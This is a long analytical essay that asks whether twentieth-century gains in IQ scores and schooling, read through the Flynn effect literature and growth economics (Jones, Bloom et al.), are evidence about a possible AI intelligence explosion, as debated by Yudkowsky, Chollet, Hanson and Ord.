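Psychologists have a more formal way of asking whether two generations' scores mean the same thing. Suppose that a person's score on subtest $j$ depends on an underlying ability $F$:

$$\text{score}_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j F + e_j.$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ is how many points the score rises for each extra unit of ability. The intercept $\tau_j$ is the expected score of someone whose ability is at the zero point of the scale, usually the average of the first generation, so it reflects how easy the subtest is. The term $e_j$ covers everything else, including luck and skills that only this subtest needs.

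Measurement invariance requires the loadings and intercepts to be the same in both generations. Its strictest form also requires the same spread in $e_j$. If these conditions hold, two people with equal ability can expect equal scores, whichever generation they belong to. The only thing left to explain a rise in the average is a rise in ability, so the gain on each subtest must be

$$\text{gain}_j = \lambda_j \times (\text{rise in average ability}).$$

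In Flynn's figures, Similarities rose by 24 points and Information by 2, although the two subtests have much the same loading on *g*. A rise in *g* should have lifted both by similar amounts. Adding a separate verbal ability to the model does not explain the difference, because both are verbal subtests. Something other than general or verbal ability must have raised Similarities or held Information down.

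Wicherts et al. (2004) formally tested this condition in five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. They fitted the same model to an earlier and a later group, then checked how much worse it fitted when they forced the loadings and intercepts to be equal in both groups. They judged invariance between the generations untenable, and found bias in some subtests but not in others. The rise was therefore not purely a rise in the abilities the tests were built to measure, though part of it may have been.

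Invariance can fail because vocabulary becomes dated. If a test asks for the meaning of words that have dropped out of use, a young person today will score lower than an equally able person did 50 years ago. Invariance can also fail because the way people think changes. Fox and Mitchum (2013) argued that, when solving analogies, people born later are readier to look for abstract relations between objects that have no obvious resemblance. They used this idea to predict which problems in Raven's would show the largest differences between people born around 1940 and around 1990, and archival answers agreed with their predictions. They also found that, among people with the same total score, those born earlier had typically worked out more of the rules, so the same score did not reflect the same reasoning.

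Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, also tested the theory successfully on problems in which people continue a series of letters or words. They compared groups of the same age, so ageing could not produce the differences. Like Flynn, they attribute the rise to a habit of abstraction, but their explanation is detailed enough to predict the answers to particular problems, which makes it better evidence than the example of dogs and rabbits.

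### Were the gains on g?

A simpler method compares the subtests' gains with their loadings on *g*. If *g* had risen, the subtests with the highest loadings should have gained most. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) cite a meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013), which pooled data on more than 17,000 people and found a correlation of −0.38 between gains and loadings, meaning that subtests that measure *g* better tended to gain less. Armstrong and Woodley add that these subtests also tend to be more heritable, and take the result as a sign that the rise has mainly environmental causes.

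The correlation is solid evidence that something other than *g* rose, but it doesn't prove that *g* stayed still, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. Suppose *g* rises by 10 points, and two subtests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4. The rise in *g* lifts them by 8 and 4 points. If schools and puzzle books add another 10 points to the second subtest alone, the total gains are 8 and 14, so the subtest with the higher loading gained less even though *g* rose. To find out whether *g* rose, researchers have to separate the general gain from gains on particular subtests, and the answer depends on the model they use.

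Norway has some of the best data for testing this, because its armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954. The test covers figure matrices, similarities between words, and mathematical reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that scores rose until 1993, mainly because conscripts improved at the matrices, and then fell because they did worse at words and mathematics. The researchers attribute the rise and the fall to specific abilities and to changes in how the test worked, not to a change in general ability. They warn against using the scores to follow trends without correcting for this.

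RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary on a test publisher's forum, adds that mathematics scores ended below their 1957 level. The Norwegian researchers think that some of the words had become outdated and that schools had moved away from hand calculation. Both explanations are plausible and would lower scores without making anyone less intelligent.

The blogger Cremieux, in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, reports that the Norwegian model fitted unacceptably badly whenever the researchers forced the intercepts to be equal in every generation. Cremieux concludes that the population's intelligence has hardly changed, apart from shifts in its make-up. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because scores that are not comparable between two periods cannot show whether ability rose or stayed level. The Norwegian test also has only three parts, so its "general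 ability" is whatever matrices, words and sums have in common. A broader set of subtests might have given a different answer.

Researchers in Vienna have also looked for changes in *g* by examining the correlations between subtests that define it. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) compares 1,392 Austrians tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and reports that scores rose while these correlations weakened. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) identifies the same weakening as one reason why scores have recently fallen in some places. The suggested cause of the weaker correlations is that people now specialise, developing some abilities much further than others.

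In this work, "decreasing *g*" means that the common factor explains less of the differences between people. Their average general ability may not have fallen at all. The makeup of the Austrian samples also changed, which could affect both results. The share of participants in the second-highest of five educational levels rose from 24% in 2005 to 41% in 2018.

Invariance sometimes holds. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared representative samples of German secondary-school students on reasoning with figures. Invariance held, and scores fell. Researchers can therefore sometimes make a fair comparison over one decade and on one type of task. This makes the failures over longer periods more informative, since they are not simply a flaw in the method.

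The most detailed recent evidence comes from the twins in Louisville. Giangrande and colleagues began with a model in which all of the rise passed through *g*, and estimated a gain in *g* of 3.1 points a decade. When they then let one subtest at a time depart from this pattern, eight of the 11 did. Subtests that involve pictures and blocks tended to gain more than their loadings on *g* implied, and verbal subtests tended to gain less. They call the departures small to moderate, but the largest, for Vocabulary and Coding, were about 3.25 points a decade, as large as the estimated gain in *g*.

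The estimate of 3.1 points is hard to accept as it stands, because it comes from a model that assumes the proportional pattern that the same data contradict. The model also fitted poorly, scoring about 0.62 on two common indices of fit where researchers usually look for at least 0.95. Giangrande and colleagues suggest that a single factor is too simple for these tests and that a model with several might do better. Scores rose broadly, but a large part of the rise was uneven, and we can't tell exactly from the data how much of it was a rise in *g*.

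### Whether hollow gains still matter

Critics of the Flynn effect call gains that do not follow the loadings on *g* "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject the word. They argue that *g* is a statistical summary and not intelligence itself, and that other theories explain the correlations between tests equally well. They also point out that nobody calls the harm from iodine deficiency, fetal alcohol syndrome or a head injury hollow, though it does not follow the loadings on *g* either.

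An improver can do better research without a higher *g* if the skills that research uses improve. By Flynn's figures, the children of 2002 were far better than those of 1947 at seeing abstract similarities and patterns, but hardly better at arithmetic or vocabulary. Research draws on all of these skills, so the improver's ability probably rose over that period, but by much less than 18 IQ points. The rise in scores is therefore a weak test of what happens when the improver becomes more able, and the sceptic has to rely more on longer schooling and the larger number of researchers.

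If general ability stayed level for a century while test scores rose, that is also a problem for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion. Societies spent far more on schools, medicine and science during that century, so people were not good at raising general ability, at least by the methods they tried. The century would be a poor test of whether abler people do better work, though, since people would not have become abler in general.

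Few of those methods aimed at general ability, however, and Flynn thinks schools and universities missed an opportunity. He lists concepts that sharpen anyone's thinking once learnt, including the control group, the random sample, the placebo and the market. Most are less than 200 years old. He argues that no graduate learns to use more than a small part of the list, because universities divide into specialities.

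## The case that better minds helped but problems grew harder

Some growth economists agree with sceptics that people became better schooled and probably more able, at least in some of the skills that research uses, and that progress still did not speed up. But they think new ideas became harder to find over the same decades, and that this offset the gain. On this view, growth would have slowed if researchers had stayed as few and as briefly schooled as they were in 1930.

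### A model of how technology grows

The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out the semi-endogenous growth model behind this view. Any number of people can use the same idea at once. A thousand workers need a thousand computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. Since people find the ideas, it also depends on how many people are looking.

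The model has one central equation. If $A$ is the level of technology and $L$ is research input, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their quality, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly research input raises technology. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and below 1 they do less than that because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast further advances get harder, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$ to get technology's growth rate:

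$$g = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

Suppose 100 researchers raise technology by 2% a year, with $\lambda = 1$. If $\beta$ is 3, the same 100 people will raise it by only 0.25% a year once it has doubled, and keeping up the 2% will take 800. If $\beta$ is 0.2, growth after the doubling will fall only to 1.7%, and 115 researchers will restore it to 2%. Thorstad's unstocked fishing pond illustrates a $\beta$ above 0. Chollet's imaginary field of 100 discoveries behaves as if $\lambda$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 2, until the discoveries start to run out.

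Now let research input grow at a steady rate $n$. Technology can grow steadily only if $L^{\lambda}$ rises as fast as $A^{\beta}$, which means that $\lambda n = \beta g$. So the long-run growth rate is

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, n,$$

and rearranging the equation for the growth rate gives the level of technology at any time along the path:

$$A = \left(\frac{\delta}{g}\right)^{1/\beta} L^{\lambda/\beta}.$$

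Suppose every researcher suddenly becomes $m$ times as productive, and research input then keeps growing at its old rate from that higher level. Long-run growth does not change, because it depends only on $n$ and the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, but the path of technology moves up by a factor of $m^{\lambda/\beta}$. If the ratio is 1/3, doubling research input leaves technology 26% higher than it would otherwise have been. Jones calls this a "level effect."

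Technology does grow faster for a while as it moves up to the new path. Jones calculates that if technology is growing at 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%, half the extra growth disappears within 14 years when $\beta$ is 3, but only after 203 years when $\beta$ is 0.2. So a permanent improvement in researchers could look like a brief spurt in one field and a lasting acceleration in another.

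The *returns ratio* $\lambda/\beta$ also determines whether growth can run away. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why, using a case in which AI systems do all the research. If $C$ is the amount of computing power and $A$ is how efficiently the software uses it, research input is $C \times A$. Putting that into the growth equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

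The growth rate of $A$ is now proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, every advance speeds up the next, and $A$ tends to infinity in finite time. If $\lambda$ is smaller, growth slows even though the researchers keep improving. A 1% rise in technology supplies 1% more research input, which eventually raises technology by another $\lambda/\beta$ per cent, the returns ratio. Human research has never had this feedback, because technology does not turn into people one for one. The number of researchers grew because populations grew and because societies chose to send more people into research.

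### The rising cost of each advance

The main evidence that advances get harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They concluded that research effort was rising and research productivity falling everywhere they looked. Research productivity here means the growth rate of a technology divided by the research input behind it. The 2017 working paper version explains the method at length.

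"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology across the American economy by total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the quantity of labour and equipment. Its growth rate has been stable or declined since the 1930s. Over the same period, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity, which is that growth rate divided by research effort, fell 41-fold. Most of the fall comes from the extra effort, and less than a factor of 2 comes from slower growth. At this pace research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

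From 1971, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. To keep that up, the industry in 2014 was using 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues included early firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would have exaggerated the rise. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Even their most conservative count shows an eightfold increase in research effort.

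The trend in medicine was less regular. For cancer treatments, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, more than 8 years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published trial, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Bloom and colleagues infer that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

They estimated $\beta$ by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which the technology improved. For chips that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3. The table gives their estimates of $\beta$, and its last column is $1/\beta$, which is the returns ratio if $\lambda$ is 1. The ranges for crops reflect two ways of counting the relevant research.

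| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Returns ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
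| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 at β = 2.5 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Nobody knows the right value of $\lambda$, but when growth is steady, the returns ratio doesn't depend on it. The ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research input, which for chips is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5. A lower $\lambda$ implies a proportionally lower $\beta$, so the ratio stays the same. The low ratio for the whole economy is therefore fairly reliable, provided the figures for research input are right.

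### How Bloom and colleagues count a researcher

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If that income is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million on salaries has 100 "effective researchers". If it then hires 100 weaker people at $60,000 each, its count rises by only 60. The method therefore allows for the possibility that growing professions have to hire less talented people. Bloom and colleagues note that if colleges admitted weaker students over time, the average graduate's pay would have risen too slowly to be a fair yardstick, and the method would overstate research effort. The results were similar when they used national income per person instead.

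The same adjustment hides any general improvement in graduates, which is the change that matters most for the sceptical argument. Suppose that graduates in general become 40% more productive and their pay rises by 40% as a result. The laboratory's wage bill and the graduate wage used to adjust it both rise by 40%, so the measured number of effective researchers does not change. The 23-fold rise therefore counts researchers in units of the average graduate of each period. If researchers in the 2000s were 1.4 times as productive as those of the 1930s, true research input rose 32-fold and research productivity fell 57-fold, which implies that problems became harder even faster than the unadjusted figures suggest.

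This also exposes a weakness in the argument. "Difficulty" is whatever is left over when one divides growth by research input, so anything that makes research less productive counts as difficulty. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be spending more on defending their market position, and that governments may be funding a smaller share of research, which could leave less money for the basic science that other research builds on. They found that research productivity fell by 5% a year in the whole economy, by 7% in chips and by 3% to 10% for most measures of crop research. Such similar rates for very different problems could mean that ideas get harder to find in every field, but a change in how all research is organised, such as more paperwork, might produce much the same pattern.

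Other writers have mostly confirmed that the productivity of research fell. The blog Nintil notes that Böeing and Hünermund extended the finding beyond the United States in 2020. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy compared the study with other evidence and concluded that innovation does mostly get harder. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, adds that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged.

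There is more disagreement over the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the early working paper, points out that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. Its author finds it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. Each researcher now adds over a million times as many transistors as during that first doubling. Bloom and colleagues largely concede this, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

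The dispute is about units, and units also affect the returns ratio. If someone measured chips by the square of their density, every growth rate would double, $\beta$ would halve and the returns ratio would double, with no change in the research. A ratio above 1 therefore means runaway growth only if technology is measured by the amount of research it can do, as in Ord's example. The ratio of 5 for chips would be explosive if doubling a chip's density doubled the research input for the next chip. Doubling density has not done this in the past, because engineers and factories supply much of that input. For the same reason, the low ratio for the whole economy shows that adding researchers has brought diminishing returns in productivity, but it does not quite show that a loop of improving minds would slow down and stop.

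### Where American growth came from

Charles Jones has used the model to break down American growth since 1950, in what he calls a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. Output per person grew by about 2% a year on average over that period.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Longer schooling of the workforce | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 |
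| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More people | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The figure for schooling is the easiest to check. Average schooling in the United States rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or slightly less than one year a decade. Each extra year raises a person's earnings by 5% to 7%, so schooling raised output per worker by about 5% a decade, or 0.5% a year. The "better use" row comes mostly from the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans, which let more of them do the work they were best at.

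The two research rows are less certain. After subtracting everything else, Jones attributed the remaining 1 percentage point a year to new ideas. He assumed a returns ratio of 1/3 and a labour force growing by 1% a year, so he attributed 0.33 points to population growth and the other 0.67 to a rising share of people in research. With a ratio of 1/2, each would account for 0.5 points. He acknowledges that one figure cannot determine both the ratio and the growth of research.

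His earlier estimates put even more weight on schooling and research. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones attributed 30% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to schooling, 50% to the rising share of people doing research worldwide, and only 10% to 15% to the growth of the world's population. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) attributed more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to schooling and research together. Neither calculation accounted for improvements in how people and resources were used. The two papers' agreement is weak support because they use the same kind of model and share an author.

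If the accounting is roughly right, it explains how growth could stay steady while the people improving technology became more able. Rising shares of people in school and in research produced a series of level effects that held growth above the 0.3% a year that population growth alone would have supported. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) calls these forces "inherently temporary". The share of Americans finishing high school levelled off at about 85% in the 1990s, and the share finishing a four-year college course at about a third. The steady growth of the twentieth century would then be a long transition, and growth should slow as that transition ends.

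But the half point from schooling comes from workers who put existing ideas to better use. A nurse who can read a chart or a machinist who can follow a drawing raises output without discovering anything. Jones's equation for ideas assumes that researchers' own schooling stayed the same. The accounting therefore leaves out the effect that Good's argument is about, which is that better minds produce better ideas.

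### Why longer schooling cannot replace more researchers

Jones thinks that rising researcher quality almost certainly cannot substitute indefinitely for growing numbers of researchers. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive and every researcher gets 20 years of it, they are all much more productive than unschooled people, but each generation is no better than the last. Sustaining growth this way would require quality to rise without limit, but the human lifespan limits years of education.

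The economist Robert Lucas had assumed in 1988 that human capital, meaning people's productive knowledge and skill, could grow without limit. Jones compares the two views with a single equation. If $h$ is human capital, $u$ is the fraction of time people spend learning and $d$ is the rate at which they lose skills, then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = u h^{\psi} - d h.$$

The exponent $\psi$ measures how much existing human capital helps people to gain more. If it is below 1, $h$ settles where gains equal losses, at

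$$h = \left(\frac{u}{d}\right)^{1/(1-\psi)}.$$

This has the same form as the sum of a loop with a gain below 1. More time in school raises the logarithm of skill by $1/(1-\psi)$ times as much as it would without feedback, and then skill stops growing. With $\psi$ at 0.5, doubling the time people spend learning eventually makes them four times as skilled. Lucas assumed that $\psi$ was 1, which allows skill to grow forever. Jones says this would require a child whose parents have twice as much human capital to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and he sees essentially no evidence for that. If $\psi$ were 1, countries with long schooling would also have grown permanently faster, and growth would have accelerated as schooling lengthened, and neither happened. This is a good reason to reject a $\psi$ of 1, but it does not rule out a substantial feedback such as 0.5.

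Longer training may be a symptom of harder problems. According to Bloom and colleagues, the economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and that research teams were growing. He argued that as discoveries accumulate, researchers have to learn more before they can add anything new, and called this the "burden of knowledge". This is more specific than the claim that ideas get harder to find, because it gives a mechanism by which progress itself lengthens training.

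If he is right, part of the century's extra schooling only kept researchers level with the frontier, which fits Chollet's view of longer training as a burden. Longer training also shortens careers. If two researchers both retire at 65, one who starts at 25 works for 40 years and one who starts at 20 works for 45, so the later starter has to be 12.5% more productive each year to match the earlier one. Longer working lives can make up for some of this.

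### What five more years of school are worth

More schooling for researchers could have raised technology by about 12%. This assumes that their training grew by five years, less than the nine-year rise in average schooling, because most people who did research in 1900 had probably already been to university. At 7% a year, the top of Jones's range, five more years make a researcher $1.07^5 = 1.40$ times as productive. With a returns ratio of 1/3, that raises technology by a factor of $1.40^{1/3} = 1.12$.

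The gain would also take time to arrive. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, if all researchers improved at once while technology was growing by 1% a year, growth would jump to 1.4%. After 18 years it would have fallen to 1.2%, and technology would be about 5% above its old path. The improvement was actually spread over several generations, so it would have raised annual growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. That is too small to detect, because growth figures vary by more than this from one decade to the next.

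| Change in research input | Input multiplied by | Technology ends up higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Five more years of school, at 5% each | 1.28 | 8% |
| Five more years of school, at 7% each | 1.40 | 12% |
| The same, with 40 working years instead of 45 | 1.24 | 8% |
| Five more years at 7%, and researchers twice as able for other reasons | 2.8 | 41% |
| Measured rise in US research effort since the 1930s | 23 | 184% |

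The last row uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year. At that rate, a 40% improvement in every researcher is worth about eight years of ordinary growth in research effort. Even the fourth row, which generously adds a doubling of ability that nobody has shown happened, gives a far smaller effect than the increase in the number of researchers. Steady growth in the twentieth century is therefore mostly evidence about what happens when a society adds researchers, and only slightly about what happens when it improves them.

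The 7% figure may be too high or too low for this purpose. It comes from comparing the earnings of people alive at the same time, and a year of school that puts one person ahead of another does not necessarily put a whole generation ahead of its parents. IQ points have the same problem. Earnings may also be a poor guide to research, where a small difference in skill might decide whether someone makes a discovery.

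A sceptic can reply that the model treats numbers and quality as interchangeable. If one researcher who is 1.4 times as productive is worth 1.4 ordinary ones, a 23-fold rise in effort is a very good test of both, and the returns were low. This reply depends on that assumption. Adding researchers can lead to duplication, because two people may make the same discovery, but one better researcher does not duplicate her own work. If $\lambda$ is 3/4 for numbers and the returns ratio is still 1/3, then $\beta$ is 2.25. If quality has no duplication penalty at all, a 40% improvement in it raises technology by 16% instead of 12%. The difference would be far greater if only exceptional people could solve some problems, however many ordinary researchers worked on them.

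The same substitution is common in models of AI research. Ord points out that when $A$ stands for computational efficiency, progress means running more copies of a researcher who is no cleverer than before. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks economists have yet to model an actual intelligence explosion.

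## The case that human improvement says little about AI

The economists' model treats a better AI researcher much like a better-schooled human one. Some writers on AI think this comparison fails because engineers can copy an AI, run it faster and change how it works, while nobody in the twentieth century could do any of that to a person. If an intelligence explosion needs these abilities, people could not have produced one, and the fact that they didn't is no evidence about machines.

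Yudkowsky makes the fullest case for this view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and in the reply to Chollet that MIRI published. In the reply, he judges only whether Chollet's arguments are valid and does not try to prove that an explosion will happen.

### Mild loops and violent ones

Chollet gave factory robots, empires and investments as examples of systems that improve themselves without exploding. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepts that positive feedback is everywhere, but says that some loops run far faster than others. For example, neutrons in an atomic bomb release more neutrons much faster than human neurons fire. Chollet's examples show that feedback can be mild, but they don't show that it always is.

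He calls the mistake "precedented, therefore harmless". Someone making it might argue that people could cope with a supernova because hydrogen bombs also make enormous heat by fusing light elements, and governments have kept those under control. Supernovae and hydrogen bombs do belong to one category, but the same precautions wouldn't necessarily work for both.

This is logically correct, but Chollet's argument is better read as induction. He points to many self-improvement loops, none of which led to runaway growth, and expects the next one to resemble them. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length about whether it will. Hanson favours what psychologists call the "outside view", predicting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. For example, people estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from this year's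 plans.

Yudkowsky prefers to look for causes, and cites a 1976 criticism by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When it abandoned that policy to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off, which had depended on the old policy, shifted.

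The pace of Moore's law may likewise depend on engineers' brains running at a constant speed. Yudkowsky estimates that minds thinking a million times faster than people are physically possible. Such minds would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Engineers that fast would still have to wait for factories, but he doubts they would need the usual 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

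Hanson answers that anyone can invent hidden causes, and that people should trust a theory on unfamiliar cases only after it has worked on familiar ones. Yudkowsky replies that people who reason from precedent can't agree on which precedent to use. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolates Moore's law, while Hanson extrapolates the speed-ups that came with farming and industry. The century of rising IQ scores is another candidate, but not the obvious choice. Yudkowsky concedes, though, that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data. His criticism weakens the human precedent but doesn't offer an equally well-measured alternative.

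### One design, taught afresh each time

People have made all known technological progress with brains of essentially the same design, and Yudkowsky's case relies heavily on this point. They used what they gained from farming, science and computers to build better tools, but they could not use it to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve how their neurons process information. Schools and better food change how well a brain develops and what it learns, which is like improving an AI's training without changing its design.

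Individuals hardly differ in design either, for a reason Yudkowsky gives in the MIRI reply. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, each carried by half the population. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, and most of their children wouldn't inherit the full set. Natural selection therefore can't build complicated machinery that only a few people have. Even the greatest scientists differ from ordinary people only by variation within the same design.

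AI developers can change a system's design as well as its training. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played the board game Go against itself and within three days was far better than any human. It had a simpler design than its predecessor, and it learned without human games or any of the other knowledge that players had accumulated over centuries, with books, teachers and thousands of people thinking in parallel.

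Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are exact and every game has a winner, so a program can generate its own practice and score it. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has also relied on tasks whose results a computer can check, and that performance may stall where it can't. In AI research, a computer can time a faster algorithm but can't easily score the choice of which problem to work on. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that skill can exceed human limits, but only weak evidence that a program could improve at research in the same way.

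The other large difference is that AI programs can be copied. Every child has to learn to read, count and reason from the beginning, and researchers spend many years in school before they contribute anything. Yudkowsky counts most of this as duplicated work. If each researcher needs 20 years of education, 1,000 researchers need 20,000 years in total. Developers who have trained one capable program can run 1,000 copies for the price of the computing.

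That price has been falling quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of four or more each year. If it kept falling by a factor of four, work that costs $1 billion today would cost slightly less than $1,000 in ten years. The report adds that the most useful systems may need ever more computing, which would offset part of the saving. Still, the cost of a human researcher had no comparable fall, and researchers' training grew longer during the century.

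Yudkowsky illustrates the value of copying with a 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat a team of more than 50,000 volunteers coordinated by four young chess stars. The game lasted four months, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The volunteers could share ideas only in words, whereas a team of programs could have copied its best member's skill to all the others. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions, and admits that this weakens the example considerably.

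Copying AI systems produces more researchers, and that was tried over the century. Research effort rose enormously, and growth did not speed up. Yudkowsky accepts that science scales "ludicrously poorly" as more people join. He mostly blames human institutions, such as funding committees, and suspects that an organisation has room for only a few people allowed to do something important, though he says the sociology of science is not his field. He concedes that if the cause is instead that research is getting harder, as Bloom and colleagues think, AI systems spreading onto more hardware would scale little better than human scientists.

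His case therefore depends more on the quality of minds than on their number. For a given amount of computing power, he expects larger or faster minds to achieve more than additional ones, and better-designed minds to achieve the most. He observes that no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one human. The growth economists instead assume that doubling a researcher's productivity has the same effect as adding a second researcher. Few people would defend that assumption when comparing chimpanzees with humans, but nobody knows how far above present human ability it starts to fail.

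### The growth of hominid brains

Schooling did not change the design of the brain, so Yudkowsky turns to the evolution of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and use about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought little advantage, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain that did the same work using less energy. Hominid brains grew instead. Better processing must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as people sometimes spend more on lighting after lamps become efficient.

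He also argues from timing. By his rough dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early hominid, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each brain improvement had been ten times as hard to find as the one before, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one.

The benefits of successive helpful mutations also could not have kept shrinking. Mutations with tiny benefits almost always disappear, so evolution would have stalled if the benefits had shrunk too far. A mutation that raises its bearers' reproductive success by a fraction $s$ has only about a $2s$ chance of spreading through the whole population. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance, and if it succeeds, it takes about 875 generations to spread through 500,000 individuals.

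All this is reasonable evidence that better brains did not become drastically harder to produce over that stretch of evolution. Its advantage over IQ scores is that it concerns changes in design. But natural selection made those changes, and it does not get better at improving brains as brains improve. Cleverer hominids did not design cleverer children in a feedback loop, so the fossil record can be evidence only about how hard brains were to improve, not about how strong such feedback would be.

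Yudkowsky raises other difficulties. Competition between hominids may have depended more and more on brains, so later improvements would have been selected for more strongly, making diminishing returns harder to see. Small mental advantages may also have brought outsized rewards if everyone wanted the cleverest mate. And much of the human lead over chimpanzees may come from language, which allowed knowledge to accumulate. If language was a one-time gain, we can't expect machines to repeat it. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed every such threshold, but admits that growth records can hardly settle the question.

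### How long one round takes

One round of the human loop takes a whole upbringing, while AI developers can train a new system in months. To see how much the difference matters, suppose that both loops have a gain of 1.1. The number of rounds it takes for a lead in ability to double is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.1} \approx 7.3.$$

At 28 years a round, that is about 200 years. At three months a round, it is less than two.

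| Loop gain | Rounds for a lead to double | At 28 years a round | At three months a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14.2 | 398 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 204 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 48 years | 5 months |
| 2 | 1 | 28 years | 3 months |

With a loop gain of 1.1, a lead that began in 1900 would have grown by only about 40% by 2000, and better nutrition and longer schooling could easily have hidden that growth. This is the best reason to doubt that the twentieth century was a fair test.

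A shorter loop does not raise the loop gain, however. At a gain of 0.9, a lead shrinks by half in 6.6 rounds, which takes about 184 years for people and 20 months for machines at three months a round. The gain of 1.1 is also an assumption for both loops, and people and machines may have different gains.

Some human feedback loops also ran much faster than the one from parents to children. Engineers used each generation of computer chips to design the next, some 20 times between 1971 and 2014, without an explosion. So slow feedback can explain why human ability didn't explode, but not why technology as a whole didn't. Yudkowsky would answer that the engineers' brains, which did the thinking, never got faster as the chips improved.

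Ord has worked out how the length of a round limits growth in general. He asks under what conditions capability would pass every finite level before some fixed date, so that its graph would have a vertical asymptote at that date. The growth equation can give one when the returns ratio is above 1, but it treats feedback as instantaneous. In practice, developers have to design, train and start using a system before it can help with its successor.

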